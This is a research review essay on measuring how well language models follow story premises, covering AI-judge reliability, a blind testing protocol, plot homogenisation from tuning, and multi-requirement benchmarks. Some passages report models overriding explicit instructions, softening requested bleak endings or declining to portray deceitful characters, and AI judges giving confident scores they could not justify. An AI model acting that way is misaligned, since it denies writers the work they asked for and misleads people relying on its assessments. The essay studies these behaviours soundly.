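In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel had four language models rate the same 1,056 stories. The best judge, a 13-billion-parameter model called Beluga, ranked the story-generation systems almost as well as a single human rater did, with an average correlation with the human ranking of 0.70 compared with 0.73. On individual stories, its average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.25. These averages cover all six criteria, including relevance.

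The two results are compatible because averaging reduces random errors. With 96 stories per system, the random error in a system's mean score is about a tenth of the error in a single story's score. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that always go in the same direction. If a judge passes every story that merely mentions its premise, a model that writes many such stories will score well however large the sample is.

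A judge can also be very consistent without being right. When Beluga rated relevance three times, its reliability was 0.88, compared with 0.48 for people, but this shows only that its own ratings were consistent with each other. Its ratings agreed slightly less with those of the human raters when it was given the detailed guidelines they had used. People who read 100 of its explanations found claims that the story didn't support in 31% of them. All four judges are now old, and current models are surely better at this, but those unsupported claims are a good reason to make any judge quote the sentence that breaks a premise.

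More recent evidence on judges mostly concerns preference. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit and measured how often a judge picked the story that people preferred. Guessing would give 50%. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and models that Fein and colleagues trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. The trained judges were less accurate when they reasoned in writing before choosing.

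None of this measures adherence to the premise. If Reddit readers enjoy the clerk's lie, a perfect predictor of their preferences would rank the trial story above a duller one in which nobody lies. A judge with 78% accuracy on LitBench might be much better or much worse at spotting a broken premise.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) used 100 human-written stories from the WritingPrompts dataset and 100 new ones by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Llama 3.3 70B and 115 people rated the stories on the same 11 aspects of creativity, without being told who or what had written them.

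People rated the human and AI stories similarly, giving them 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5 for overall creativity. Llama gave them 4.90 and 5.00, and it scored the AI stories higher on all 11 aspects. Among the human-written stories, the rank correlation between Llama's ratings and people's was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

Some of this disagreement may come from the human ratings. Each story had only about two ratings, which makes the averages noisy and lowers any correlation with them. Nine in ten raters were native Italian speakers, and some may have read the human-written stories in machine translation. Llama 3.3 is also an older open model, so the figures may not apply to the strongest judges of late 2026.

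One of the 11 aspects, effectiveness, includes whether a story satisfies its prompt, and another, usefulness, includes whether it is consistent with the initial request. But Llama, the judge, received only the story and a definition of the aspect, not the prompt. Its instructions were to give a 3 when it couldn't judge. It still gave all 100 AI stories full marks for effectiveness. Their usefulness scores averaged 4.07, with a standard error of 0.17. For 100 scores between 1 and 5, a standard error that large is possible only if more than nine in ten of them were close to 1 or 5.

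These scores are evidence that a judge may give a confident verdict on a question it cannot answer. They aren't evidence about adherence, although two of the columns appear to measure it. Readers of a published adherence score should check that the judge had the prompt.

Scores also depend on which model does the judging. When Pham and colleagues tried an OpenAI model as their judge of quality, it gave GPT-5's ordinary stories 6.53 out of 7, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same stories 4.20. They suspected that the OpenAI judge favored GPT-5, and used Claude instead. They may be right, but the OpenAI judge also scored Qwen's stories 2.2 points higher than Claude did, so much of the gap could be because it gives higher scores in general. Either way, the two judges' scores can't be compared directly.

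### A sound protocol

Before anyone generates a story, the tester should write the checklist, decide what earns a half mark and settle doubtful cases, such as whether a visiting salesman can lie. The checklist should group the premise items separately and include among them whether the main events depend on the premise. Short stories are easier to check, since AI judges miss many of the errors in very long ones.

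Each model then writes several stories per prompt, because its word choice is partly random. If a model follows a certain premise four times out of five, a single story will usually make it look perfect, and even five stories will all follow the premise about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Using many premises also matters. Fifty stories about Harrow Ferry can give a precise estimate of how a model handles towns without lies, but five stories for each of ten premises give a better idea of how it handles premises in general. The results should count refusals and unfinished stories separately.

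For every premise, the model should also write control stories from the same prompt with the premise removed:

> Write a first-person story of at most 600 words set in the town of Harrow Ferry. Include a brass bell, and end with a departure.

Many short stories contain no lies anyway. If nobody lies in 14 of 20 control stories, which are written without the premise, and in 19 of 20 stories written with it, the premise has raised the pass rate from 70% to 95%. Without the controls, the model would get credit for the full 95% rather than the 25-point increase. The control stories should score much lower on whether events depend on the premise. If they don't, the judge is probably reading the premise into stories that never had one.

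Scoring only works if it is blind, meaning that the scorer knows the premise but not which model wrote a story or whether its prompt contained the premise. The tester therefore mixes the stories written with and without the premise in the prompt. The tester also deletes any remarks around the story, because an opening like "Here is a tale of a town without lies" reveals that the prompt contained the premise. It's sensible to choose an AI judge from a different developer than the models under test. If the judge compares stories in pairs, the tester should present each pair in both orders.

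Adherence and quality need separate scores from separate runs. When Tutone and colleagues asked their judge for all 11 ratings at once, the ratings tended to move together, so they switched to a fresh run for each aspect. The same could easily happen if one run had to decide both whether a story is beautiful and whether a clerk lies in it. A scorer assessing only the prose doesn't need to see the prompt. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly separated quality, novelty and diversity when they tested the creativity of 17 models, and found that novelty often correlated weakly or negatively with the other measures.

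People check the AI judge's marks. Hou and colleagues collected judgements from trained researchers or subject experts for every measure that relied on an AI judge. They tested statistically whether the judge could replace a human annotator, and left out tasks where no judge they found agreed well enough with people. Someone testing premise adherence can do the same for each item on the checklist. Two people mark a sample of stories independently, and the tester compares their marks with each other before comparing them with the judge's.

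The sample has to contain enough failures, or the check will have the same problem as the one with 29 faithful stories out of 30. Current models may not produce many failures in short stories, but a tester can make some by taking stories that follow their premise and adding one lie to each. Thirty would be a reasonable number. A judge that catches ten planted lies out of ten could still miss up to about a quarter of such lies, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it catches 30 out of 30, that limit falls to about 10%. Planted lies may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the sample should also include some real failures.

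Checking an AI judge against human readers can also correct the reported failure rate. Suppose the judge finds a broken premise in 3% of a model's stories, and the human check shows that it catches half of all failures and raises no false alarms. The better estimate is then 6%.

The tester can also use the control stories to see what a model writes about a small river town without the premise, and compare them with the stories written with it. If both sets are full of rising water, widowed ferrymen and boats leaving at dawn, the model has probably written its usual story and added a sentence about lying.

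## Why models turn unusual premises into familiar stories

Khatun and Brown asked four models for stories in which unicorns exist, zombies are real or the Easter Bunny is real, and kept getting the same familiar plot. Everybody thinks the creature is imaginary until someone ventures deep into the jungle, or camps in the garden overnight, and finds one. They report that none of the stories treated unicorns as ordinary animals that had always been there, like cows.

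Khatun and Brown first tested how consistently four models from 2023 answered questions about what is true. They then gave the models the prompt "Please write a short 500-word story where the following statement is true", followed by one of 20 statements. Ten statements came from fiction and legend, and the other ten were conspiracy theories, such as the moon landing being a hoax. Most of the stories based on conspiracy theories had similar plots, in which the world believes a lie until a few brave people expose it.

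| Model | Answers to questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | The steadiest of all | Made the statement true, but always with the same outline: the world doubts it and someone proves it |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Fairly steady, but evasive on controversial topics | Mostly followed the statement; one story didn't, and another only touched on it |
| Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | Some contradictions | Often left the statement as one person's belief, which sometimes came true |
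| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Indirect, with some contradictions | Ignored the statement or merely mentioned it more often than the others |

Khatun and Brown overstate the uniformity a little. They write that all the fiction stories had the "same exact pattern", but one of the samples they print does not. Its statement is that Skin-walkers are medicine men who have become evil and can change shape. The story opens with Skin-walkers living openly among their people, who respect and fear them, so nobody has to discover anything. (It breaks the statement in a different way, since its hero is a good Skin-walker.)

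### Do models lack a picture of the world?

Khatun and Brown suspect that the models write such similar stories because they have no "state", a fixed picture of a world that an author could change in one place while keeping the rest. To look for one, they asked nine models about 885 statements, covering facts, misconceptions, stereotypes, conspiracy theories, controversies and fiction. Each statement came in four wordings that should get the same answer, such as "Is this true?" and "I believe the following statement is true. Do you think I am right?" In a fifth, the user believed the statement was false, so the answer should flip.

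No model was perfectly consistent. Mistral-7B confirmed a claim about Canadian butter in one wording and denied it in another. GPT-3 agreed with one user that affirmative action was necessary and with another that it wasn't.

The stories give the theory some support, because the two models with steadier answers also followed their statements more reliably. But there were only four models, and they differ in many other ways. The shared plot is also a problem for the theory. If an unstable picture of the world caused it, Zephyr's stories should not have had it, but they all followed the same outline. Khatun and Brown acknowledge that the similarity kept them from confirming their hypothesis.

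The questions also probably don't measure what a fiction writer needs. The reversed wording partly tests whether a model will contradict a user, which GPT-3 plainly would not do. A novelist can also have muddled views about a real subject, such as Canadian butter, and still write a good book about unicorns.

The discovery stories suggest that the models had some representation of a world. In GPT-4 Turbo's Easter Bunny story, a boy named Timmy meets the Bunny before dawn and keeps the meeting secret. In the morning the other villagers admire the eggs without knowing what he knows. To write the story, the model had to keep what is true in the village separate from what the villagers believe, at least for 500 words.

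A model that never writes about ordinary unicorns might still be able to, because failure to produce something is weak evidence of inability. As the writer Gwern puts it in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

### Two other explanations for the discovery plot

Alternatively, the models may have learned the plot from other stories. Many human stories about magical creatures begin in a world much like the reader's and have a child find the creature. On this view, the word "unicorn" in a prompt makes that plot the likely continuation, regardless of what the model could say about unicorns if asked.

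The other explanation is that the prompt allowed a story about discovering unicorns. "Unicorns exist" is true in the fabula from the first line if a single unicorn lives in a remote jungle, even if the characters don't find it until the last page. The wording may even invite a discovery, because people rarely say that something exists unless someone doubts it.

This explanation applies even more strongly to the conspiracy theories, some of which include secrecy. One statement says that the Earth is an infinite plane and that someone has faked or suppressed the evidence. A story in which everyone has always known the Earth's true shape would contradict the claim of a cover-up. Zombies are harder to explain this way, because in ChatGPT's story they appear during an outbreak on an otherwise normal day, so the statement becomes true only after the story begins.

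Three changes to the prompt would help separate the explanations:

| Request | If models lack a stable picture | If they learned the discovery plot | If the prompt allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story in which unicorns exist and everyone has always known it | Characters know about unicorns in one scene and are amazed by them in the next | A discovery anyway, or a close substitute such as finding the last unicorn | Ordinary unicorns |
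| Ten facts about daily life in that world, with no story | The facts conflict | The facts agree | The facts agree |
| The next page of a story that opens with a farmer paying a unicorn's stable fees | Unicorns soon become legendary again | Ordinary unicorns, because the discovery plot no longer fits | Ordinary unicorns |

The first request has the most effect, which is why the Harrow Ferry premise ends with "everyone there has always known it". If that clause removes the discovery plot, there was little wrong with the models' picture of the world. If the plot remains, the list of facts can show whether the problem is in how the models picture the world or in how they tell the story.

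### Premises that conflict with what a model has learned

Later research on false premises has mostly used questions rather than stories. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) includes a test in which the prompt says that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, then asks who lives in Russia. Mistral-7B answered that Li Wei did not, because the name is Chinese, and concluded that neither lived there. The premise was stated plainly just before the question, so the model can't have lost it, but a learned association between names and countries outweighed it.

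The same test showed a trade-off across languages. In English, French, Swahili and Turkish, where models recalled facts well, they also made more errors when the context contradicted those facts. This fits the second explanation better than the first, because a model with no picture of the world would have no associations to pull it away from the prompt. But Mistral-7B is a small, old model, and answering a question about two names is very different from writing a story.

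*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model can set aside one learned fact and still use the rest. An invented example would be to ask which river would be nearest to the Eiffel Tower if it stood in Rome. To answer "the Tiber", a model has to override what it knows about the tower's location and still use what it knows about Rome. Another condition adds a false premise unrelated to the question, to check that the model doesn't change answers it should leave alone. The equivalent for Harrow Ferry would be to check that people who can't lie still need to eat, sleep and pay for the ferry.

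### Happy endings and low tension

The discovery plot is one of several habits that models show. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared Wikipedia synopses of recent films with synopses written by GPT-4. For each film, GPT-4 received a reworded title, the opening situation and the genre, and wrote its own plot. Trained annotators sorted 440 of the synopses into seven shapes by how the main character's fortunes rise and fall.

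| Shape of the plot | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then a final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's plots had the "man in a hole" shape, in which someone starts out well, gets into trouble and gets out again. This was also the most common shape among the films. GPT-4 placed the major setback and the climax earlier than human writers did, which left less of the story in which things could go wrong. Tian and colleagues rightly offer preference tuning only as a possible explanation for the stories' cheerfulness, because they compared GPT-4 with people and not with an untuned version of itself.

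Relationships also look friendlier in model-written stories than in human-written ones. In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) compared about 1,000 science-fiction stories by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and their smaller versions with 168 human-written ones. A program linked characters who appeared in the same short passage and labelled each link positive or negative according to the mood of those passages. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average link score ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 for the four models and was −0.06 for the human-written stories.

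That is a big gap, but the measure is crude, since it gives two enemies who meet at a cheerful wedding a positive link. In addition, the human stories came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older, out-of-copyright books, so some of the gap may be due to when the stories were written rather than whether a person or a model wrote them.

Newer models still write stories with predictable endings. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories sentence by sentence and guess the ending 100 times at each point. Another model checked the guesses against the actual ending. In the last fifth of stories from *The New Yorker*, about 61 guesses in 100 were wrong. For stories by ten of the top models on a creative-writing leaderboard, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, about 22 were wrong. Stories by amateur human writers fell in between, at 31 and 38.

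A language model did the guessing, and it may find other models' endings easy to guess partly because it would have written them too. Sui and colleagues also asked five expert readers to rate the tension in six stories. Their ratings broadly agreed with the measure (a rank correlation of 0.66), though six stories are too few to be strong evidence. The leaderboard's AI judge gave GPT-5.2's stories 83.8 out of 100 and the *New Yorker* stories 78.6, so a developer who trusted that judge would have little reason to think GPT-5.2's stories lacked anything.

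In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) call the overall pattern kitsch, by which they mean competent, conventional work that evokes emotions nearly everyone shares. They argue that training leads to kitsch because predicting the next word favours conventional phrasing and preference tuning rewards whatever most people like.

They also tested this on readers. GPT-4o reduced ten prize-winning short stories to one-sentence premises and wrote a new story from each. Readers judged GPT-4o's story kitschier than the original in 59.5% of votes. The figure was 85.1% among readers who took "kitsch" to mean emotionally charged writing, and 31.8% among those who took it to mean bad art. Readers generally enjoyed GPT-4o's stories more, as the argument about preference tuning would lead us to expect.

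### The same prompt, the same story

Models still do this when the prompts are more varied. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) collected human stories for 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts and had ten models write their own. Judges read one story and decided which of two others for the same prompt had the more similar plot.

In a small human evaluation, readers compared a person's story with two others, one by another person and one by a model, and chose the model's story as more similar 73% of the time. GPT-5 judged a larger set that included stories by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. In the cases where it was fully confident, it chose the other person's story only 6.8% of the time.

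Thennal and Hatzel suggest that these models write something like an average story for each prompt. It resembles what many people might write, though people's actual stories vary more. An average story can still follow its premise. But if the average response to a town without lies is that the townspeople learn to value honesty, a test with only one premise would mostly measure how well that plot happens to fit the premise.

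### How preference tuning could narrow stories

Preference tuning would narrow stories if the people comparing them tended to choose the more familiar one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence of this tendency from Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that raters favour answers to which a base model (one pretrained but not tuned further) assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Researchers call this preference typicality bias.

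A little algebra shows how a mild bias can have a large effect. Preference tuning usually tries to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started with. If a story *y* had probability p(y) before tuning and gets reward r(y), the ideal result of this compromise is

p_new(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y) / β),

where β sets how strongly the model must stay close to its starting point. Now suppose that raters reward quality q(y) but also like familiar text, so that r(y) = q(y) + α · log p(y). Substituting this gives

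p_new(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y) / β).

The raters' preference for familiar text raises the model's original odds to a power. Suppose a model writes the discovery plot 75% of the time and ordinary unicorns 25% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and raters think the two are otherwise equally good. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 9 to 1, so ordinary unicorns fall to 10%. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3 and the odds become 27 to 1, so they fall below 4%. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because it only measures the raters' preference more accurately.

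But typicality bias can't explain everything in GPT-4's plots. It acts like an exponent on each story's probability, which makes common stories more common but doesn't change their ranking. Gradual falls were about three times as common as gradual rises in the human film synopses, yet gradual rises were ten times as common as gradual falls in GPT-4's. Either the model already favoured rises before preference tuning, or something rewarded happy plots regardless of how typical they were. That reward could have come from raters who liked cheerful answers, or from guidelines that told them to prefer positive and helpful ones.

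### What changes at each stage of training

The best evidence about the cause comes from models whose developers publish every stage of training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, used OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave four versions of the 32-billion-parameter model the opening of a published story and had each one continue it: the base model, the version after instruction tuning, the version after preference tuning, and the final version after a further round of reinforcement learning. A classifier then labelled the main emotion of every sentence. These are the results for stories from *The New Yorker*:

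| Share of sentences | Base model | Final model | Human original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 47% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 33% | 13% | 21% |
| Neutral | 13% | 45% | 29% |

The base model's stories are much more turbulent than the human writers' stories, and the final model's are much calmer. All the versions share the same pretraining, so later training must account for most of the change. In three other model families, the tuned versions' stories are also calmer than the base versions'.

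After instruction tuning, neutral narration grew while sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable, so these results don't show a turn towards happiness. A model that writes calmly might produce a sad Harrow Ferry story but still avoid the furious argument that the premise makes so likely.

Instruction tuning accounts for most of the loss of stylistic variety between stories, which fell from six times the human level to 0.84 times. Part of this drop may come from the prompt, because the base model received only the story's opening, while the tuned models were also told to continue it. Preference tuning accounts for more of the loss when the opening stays the same. Across five continuations of one opening, variation was 83% of the base model's after instruction tuning and about 40% after preference tuning. The same-opening comparison is more relevant to a test in which a model writes many stories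 from a single premise.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that reached a similar conclusion with factual questions, where instruction tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and preference tuning reduced it. However, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some models produce more varied text than the human writing they should match, and instruction tuning can increase or decrease that variety.

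A tuned model may still recognise unusual writing that it wouldn't produce. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that later training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences when it judges other people's writing.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Some habits come from surprisingly little data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". Half of the stories mention a lighthouse, more than a quarter have a character called Elias, and 88.3% contain at least one of 11 such words.

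Elias is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels, and the name is also rare in OLMo's pretraining data. A simple version of typicality bias, in which models exaggerate what is already common in human fiction, therefore doesn't explain its frequency. Hamilton and Mimno found the 11 words mainly in the stories used for later training, where they appear in only 3,053 of 78,958 stories. The proportion rises from 3.0% in the instruction-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

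They speculate that tuning steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters that fill many of the other stories, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice. Retraining OLMo without those 3,053 stories would test whether they are responsible. So far, the rising proportions are suggestive, but a small part of the data seems to have had a very large influence.

### Starting from a base model

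If assistant tuning causes these habits, a developer could try to avoid them by starting from a model without that tuning. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues at Pageshift Entertainment did this in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026). They argue that developers train assistants to be honest, direct and clear, whereas novels need liars, unreliable narrators and unresolved questions. They therefore trained a 14-billion-parameter base model from Mistral on about 6,000 public-domain books, each with a prompt and a detailed plan.

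They then compared first chapters written from 360 new prompts. One of the seven checks was whether important questions were still open when the chapter ended. Their model passed 32.2% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed less than 8%. Claude did better on three others, including keeping a character's goal active and making the opening situation clear.

This is consistent with the idea that assistant habits damage fiction, but the company's model both started from a base model and was trained on thousands of novels, so either could explain the result. Training an assistant model on the same books would show which mattered. The base model, supposedly free of assistant training, also had some assistant habits, and after its training on novels it could still solve about half of a set of school maths problems.

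The model also followed instructions poorly. For original fiction, the short preview of the book scored 93.7% for following the user's prompt, but the book's plan scored 54.2% for following the preview, and the first chapter scored only 39.2% for following the plan. The model might suit an author who wants unresolved mysteries, but an author who wants a town where nobody can lie would probably need to check that the first chapter keeps to that premise.

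### When the prompt asks for an unhappy story

Almost all of these results concern defaults, meaning what a model writes when the prompt leaves the choice open. Researchers did not tell GPT-4 that the film should end badly or ask for a story without a lighthouse. A model that writes gradual falls 1.3% of the time by default might write them 99% of the time on request. If so, its defaults would be dull, but it would have no problem following instructions.

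Overriding an explicit instruction is a different failure. Suppose that the Harrow Ferry prompt adds "end with Ellen alone, and with no hope that things will improve", and an invented story closes like this:

> The last lamp on the quay went out. Ellen was alone now. And yet, somewhere beneath the grief, a small light had begun to grow.

The story includes the required event, but one sentence then cancels its meaning. The story would still get full marks on a checklist that covered only whether Ellen is alone.

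One of GPT-4o's stories in the kitsch study comes close to this. The premise described a parent's guilt and despair after causing a tragic loss through negligence and substance abuse. In the human original, the father drinks on a park bench with nothing and no one to return to. GPT-4o's father also drinks alone, but then feels "a flicker of resolve" and decides that he might honour his daughter's memory by changing. The premise didn't specify an ending, so this hopeful one is still a default, but it softens the guilt and despair that the premise described.

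*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) contains a clearer example of a model overriding a premise. Models rewrite the ending of a very short story after one fact has changed. In the original, Kimmy lands in Paris, goes shopping and is very excited. In the changed version, her plane crashes into the ocean and everyone on board dies. One fine-tuned version of OLMo still had the travellers shopping and Kimmy very excited, while another, trained with a different method, wrote that the world mourned. The first version had copied the original ending word for word, so its mistake may have more to do with copying than with optimism.

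The largest relevant test concerns characters rather than endings. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, gave models 800 characters from existing fiction, with a profile, a list of traits and a scene to continue. There were 200 characters at each of four moral levels, from saints to villains. An AI judge looked for behaviour that didn't fit the character and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

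S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the worst single one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The averages were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

The prompt was explicit here, so the decline is evidence that models partly override instructions to portray bad characters. The drop of 0.59 between paragons and villains is modest, roughly the deduction for one more minor lapse per character. Most of it occurs between flawed but good people and egoists, which suggests that selfishness is harder for models to portray than outright evil.

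Models had the most trouble with traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative", and often replaced a subtle schemer with someone who was merely aggressive, so the lapses weren't simply a matter of making characters nicer. This could be because safety training discourages deception, as Yi and colleagues believe, or because scheming is hard to write. A fair comparison would include characters who are good but just as devious, such as a spy protecting refugees. If models can write the spy but not a swindler, the obstacle is the character's morality rather than the difficulty of writing a scheme.

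Safety training explains some overrides more directly. One of Khatun and Brown's conspiracy statements was that various policies were part of a plan to turn white people into a minority. ChatGPT wrote a story about a town meeting where a man argues this and narrowly loses a vote. The story fails the test as worded because the claim remains one character's opinion. But most people would not want a model to write a story in which that claim is true, so a test of premise adherence should leave out such statements or count them separately.

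Other habits appear even when the prompt isn't sensitive. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of people writing with models, found that moralising was more common on harmless topics than on sensitive ones. So a story about a baker may end with a lesson even though no safety rule required one.

Explicit instructions strongly affect how models plan stories. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Landscape*, had models plan a story by choosing 20 elements from a list of 200. With an ordinary instruction, any two of GPT-5's plans shared about nine elements, compared with about two expected by chance. When the instruction described a hopeful writer in one set of runs and a cynical writer in another, GPT-5 was about equally repetitive within each set, but the two sets used sharply different elements. An earlier paper using the same kind of task, *Style over Story* (2025), found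 that models chose a "positive" plot turn about twice as often as chance. The later result suggests that a sentence of instruction can change such a preference. Neither paper tested whether finished stories follow the plan.

A direct test would have models write from the same premise under three conditions: no instruction about the ending, an instruction to end happily, and an instruction to leave the town worse off with nobody taking comfort from it. People would score the last pages blind. The stories with no instruction would show how models end the story by default. The happy endings would show how often a model gets an ending wrong even when the tone isn't an obstacle. If a model misses 5% of the happy endings and 30% of the bleak ones, the unhappiness explains the extra 25 points.

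## How the number and timing of requirements affect adherence

Asking for a bleak ending in the Harrow Ferry prompt adds one requirement. Writers often have many more, and they may not know all of them when they start. A model that follows a premise when it is the only requirement could still fail to follow it when there are 30 others, or handle it badly when the writer adds it after the first draft.

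### From 7 requirements to 39

*CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) gave models the same writing task with 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 requirements. Each larger set keeps the previous requirements and adds eight. For 50 realistic story ideas, GPT-4 made up the requirements from the idea alone. For 50 prompts from the WritingPrompts dataset, it extracted them from a story that a person had written in reply. Five sets for each of these 100 tasks give 500 prompts in total.

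GPT-4 first writes a base story of under 500 words without seeing the requirements. The tested model then has to rewrite that story to meet them all, again in about 500 words. This keeps the stories similar enough to compare. It also makes it harder for a model to reproduce a memorised story or to string the requirements together with a few linking phrases.

Hou and colleagues, who included CS4 in their tests of creativity, print one full set of 39 requirements. In the base story, a woman named Evelyn senses other people's emotions and spends Christmas Eve in a flat full of relatives, where she comforts a cousin who has lost her job. The new version must take place in a Chicago Starbucks a week before Christmas, in a world with a vaccine that controls intuition. The vaccine doesn't work on the heroine, and society disapproves of people like her.

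The 39 requirements are a little easier to meet than their number suggests, because the base story already meets several, such as an introverted heroine and a holiday setting, and others overlap heavily. But the vaccine is a real premise, and following it through would change Evelyn's whole life. The judge only has to find a sentence in which the story meets each requirement, so a passing mention of the vaccine might be enough.

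Length is also a problem, because 39 requirements in 500 words leave about 13 words for each. Each human story meets all the requirements taken from it, so they can be met together, but Atmakuru and colleagues picked those stories from the longest in the dataset. They didn't test whether a person could meet all the requirements in 500 words.

All six models in the 2024 test had about 7 billion parameters, and all did worse as the number of requirements grew. From 7 to 39 requirements, the share met fell by about 35% for LLaMA-2 and about 20% for Gemma. But from 7 to 23 requirements, LLaMA-2's stories stayed about as coherent while meeting 25% fewer requirements, so someone who read them without the prompts would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

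A response can also meet every requirement and still barely be a story. Atmakuru and colleagues give an example in which the main character must enjoy reading at home and something surprising must happen at a school: "John enjoys reading at home. Then, something surprising happened at school!"

To capture both failures, CS4 multiplies the share of requirements met by a coherence score between 0 and 1. Here are the results for some of the models, on the 2024 prompts taken from human stories and in the later test by Hou and colleagues:

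| Model | Judge | Score with 7 requirements | Score with 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| OLMo-7B, instruction-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-7B, also preference-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 0.82 |

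LLaMA-2 does slightly better than Gemma with seven requirements but much worse with 39, so a writer with 39 requirements who relied on a seven-requirement test would have chosen the wrong model.

Preference tuning gave OLMo a lead of 0.16 with 7 requirements but only 0.04 with 39. On the prompts that GPT-4 wrote from story ideas, the lead shrank from 0.08 to almost nothing. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that preference tuning helps a model choose the better stories among those it learned in training, which is less useful when hardly any of them fit the prompt. Another possibility is that developers rarely use prompts with 39 requirements in preference tuning. The preference-tuned model lost most of its lead even though it had more room, since it ignored the length limit and wrote a median of 843 words.

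The two judges' scores aren't comparable, so the table doesn't show how much models improved between the two tests. Qwen's marks also correlated only 0.55 with human marks, on a sample of 15 stories. But within the later test, the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, fell by about 0.04 as the number of requirements rose from 7 to 39, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 0.19. Large models seem to have become much less sensitive to the number of requirements even before the 2026 models were released.

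### What an average hides

GPT-4.1's score of 0.82 means that, according to the judge, it met at least 82% of the 39 requirements, since coherence can't exceed 1. It could still have missed about seven in a typical story. If it missed the premise, the result would not be the story the writer asked for, but the share of requirements met would fall by only 1/39, or 2.6 percentage points.

Averages also make long lists look easier than they are. Suppose a model meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average is 95% however long the list is, but the chance that it meets all *k* requirements is

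0.95ᵏ.

If a model meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all of them 70% of the time when there are 7 and 14% of the time when there are 39. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (August 2026), which studies requirements that a program can check, reports how often models meet individual requirements and how often they meet all of them. Models that meet individual requirements 45% of the time may meet all of them in only 12% of their answers. The paper defines a model's "compositional half-life" as the smallest number of requirements at which it meets all of them less than half the time. That number is 14 for the model with a 95% success rate.

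Failures in stories probably aren't independent. If a model doesn't move Evelyn to Starbucks, it will probably also miss the requirement that she counts letters on the menu board to block out other people's feelings. This clustering makes complete success more common than the formula predicts for the same average. On the other hand, the formula doesn't account for longer lists making each requirement harder to meet, as they did in CS4.

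Some requirements are also much harder than others. Atmakuru and colleagues checked 585 marks by hand for the three versions of OLMo and used GPT-4 to help examine the rest. The requirements that all three versions met mostly called for specific events, or a style or tone. All three failed when a requirement involved obscure knowledge or interactions between characters or plot lines. The Harrow Ferry premise would probably be hard too, since it affects every conversation in the story.

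Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) used CS4 in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* to test whether methods for reducing factual errors change how models write. In one method, the model drafts a story, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises. This method hardly changed the combined score for small Llama and Mistral models, whatever the number of requirements, although the checks might have caught some that the draft missed.

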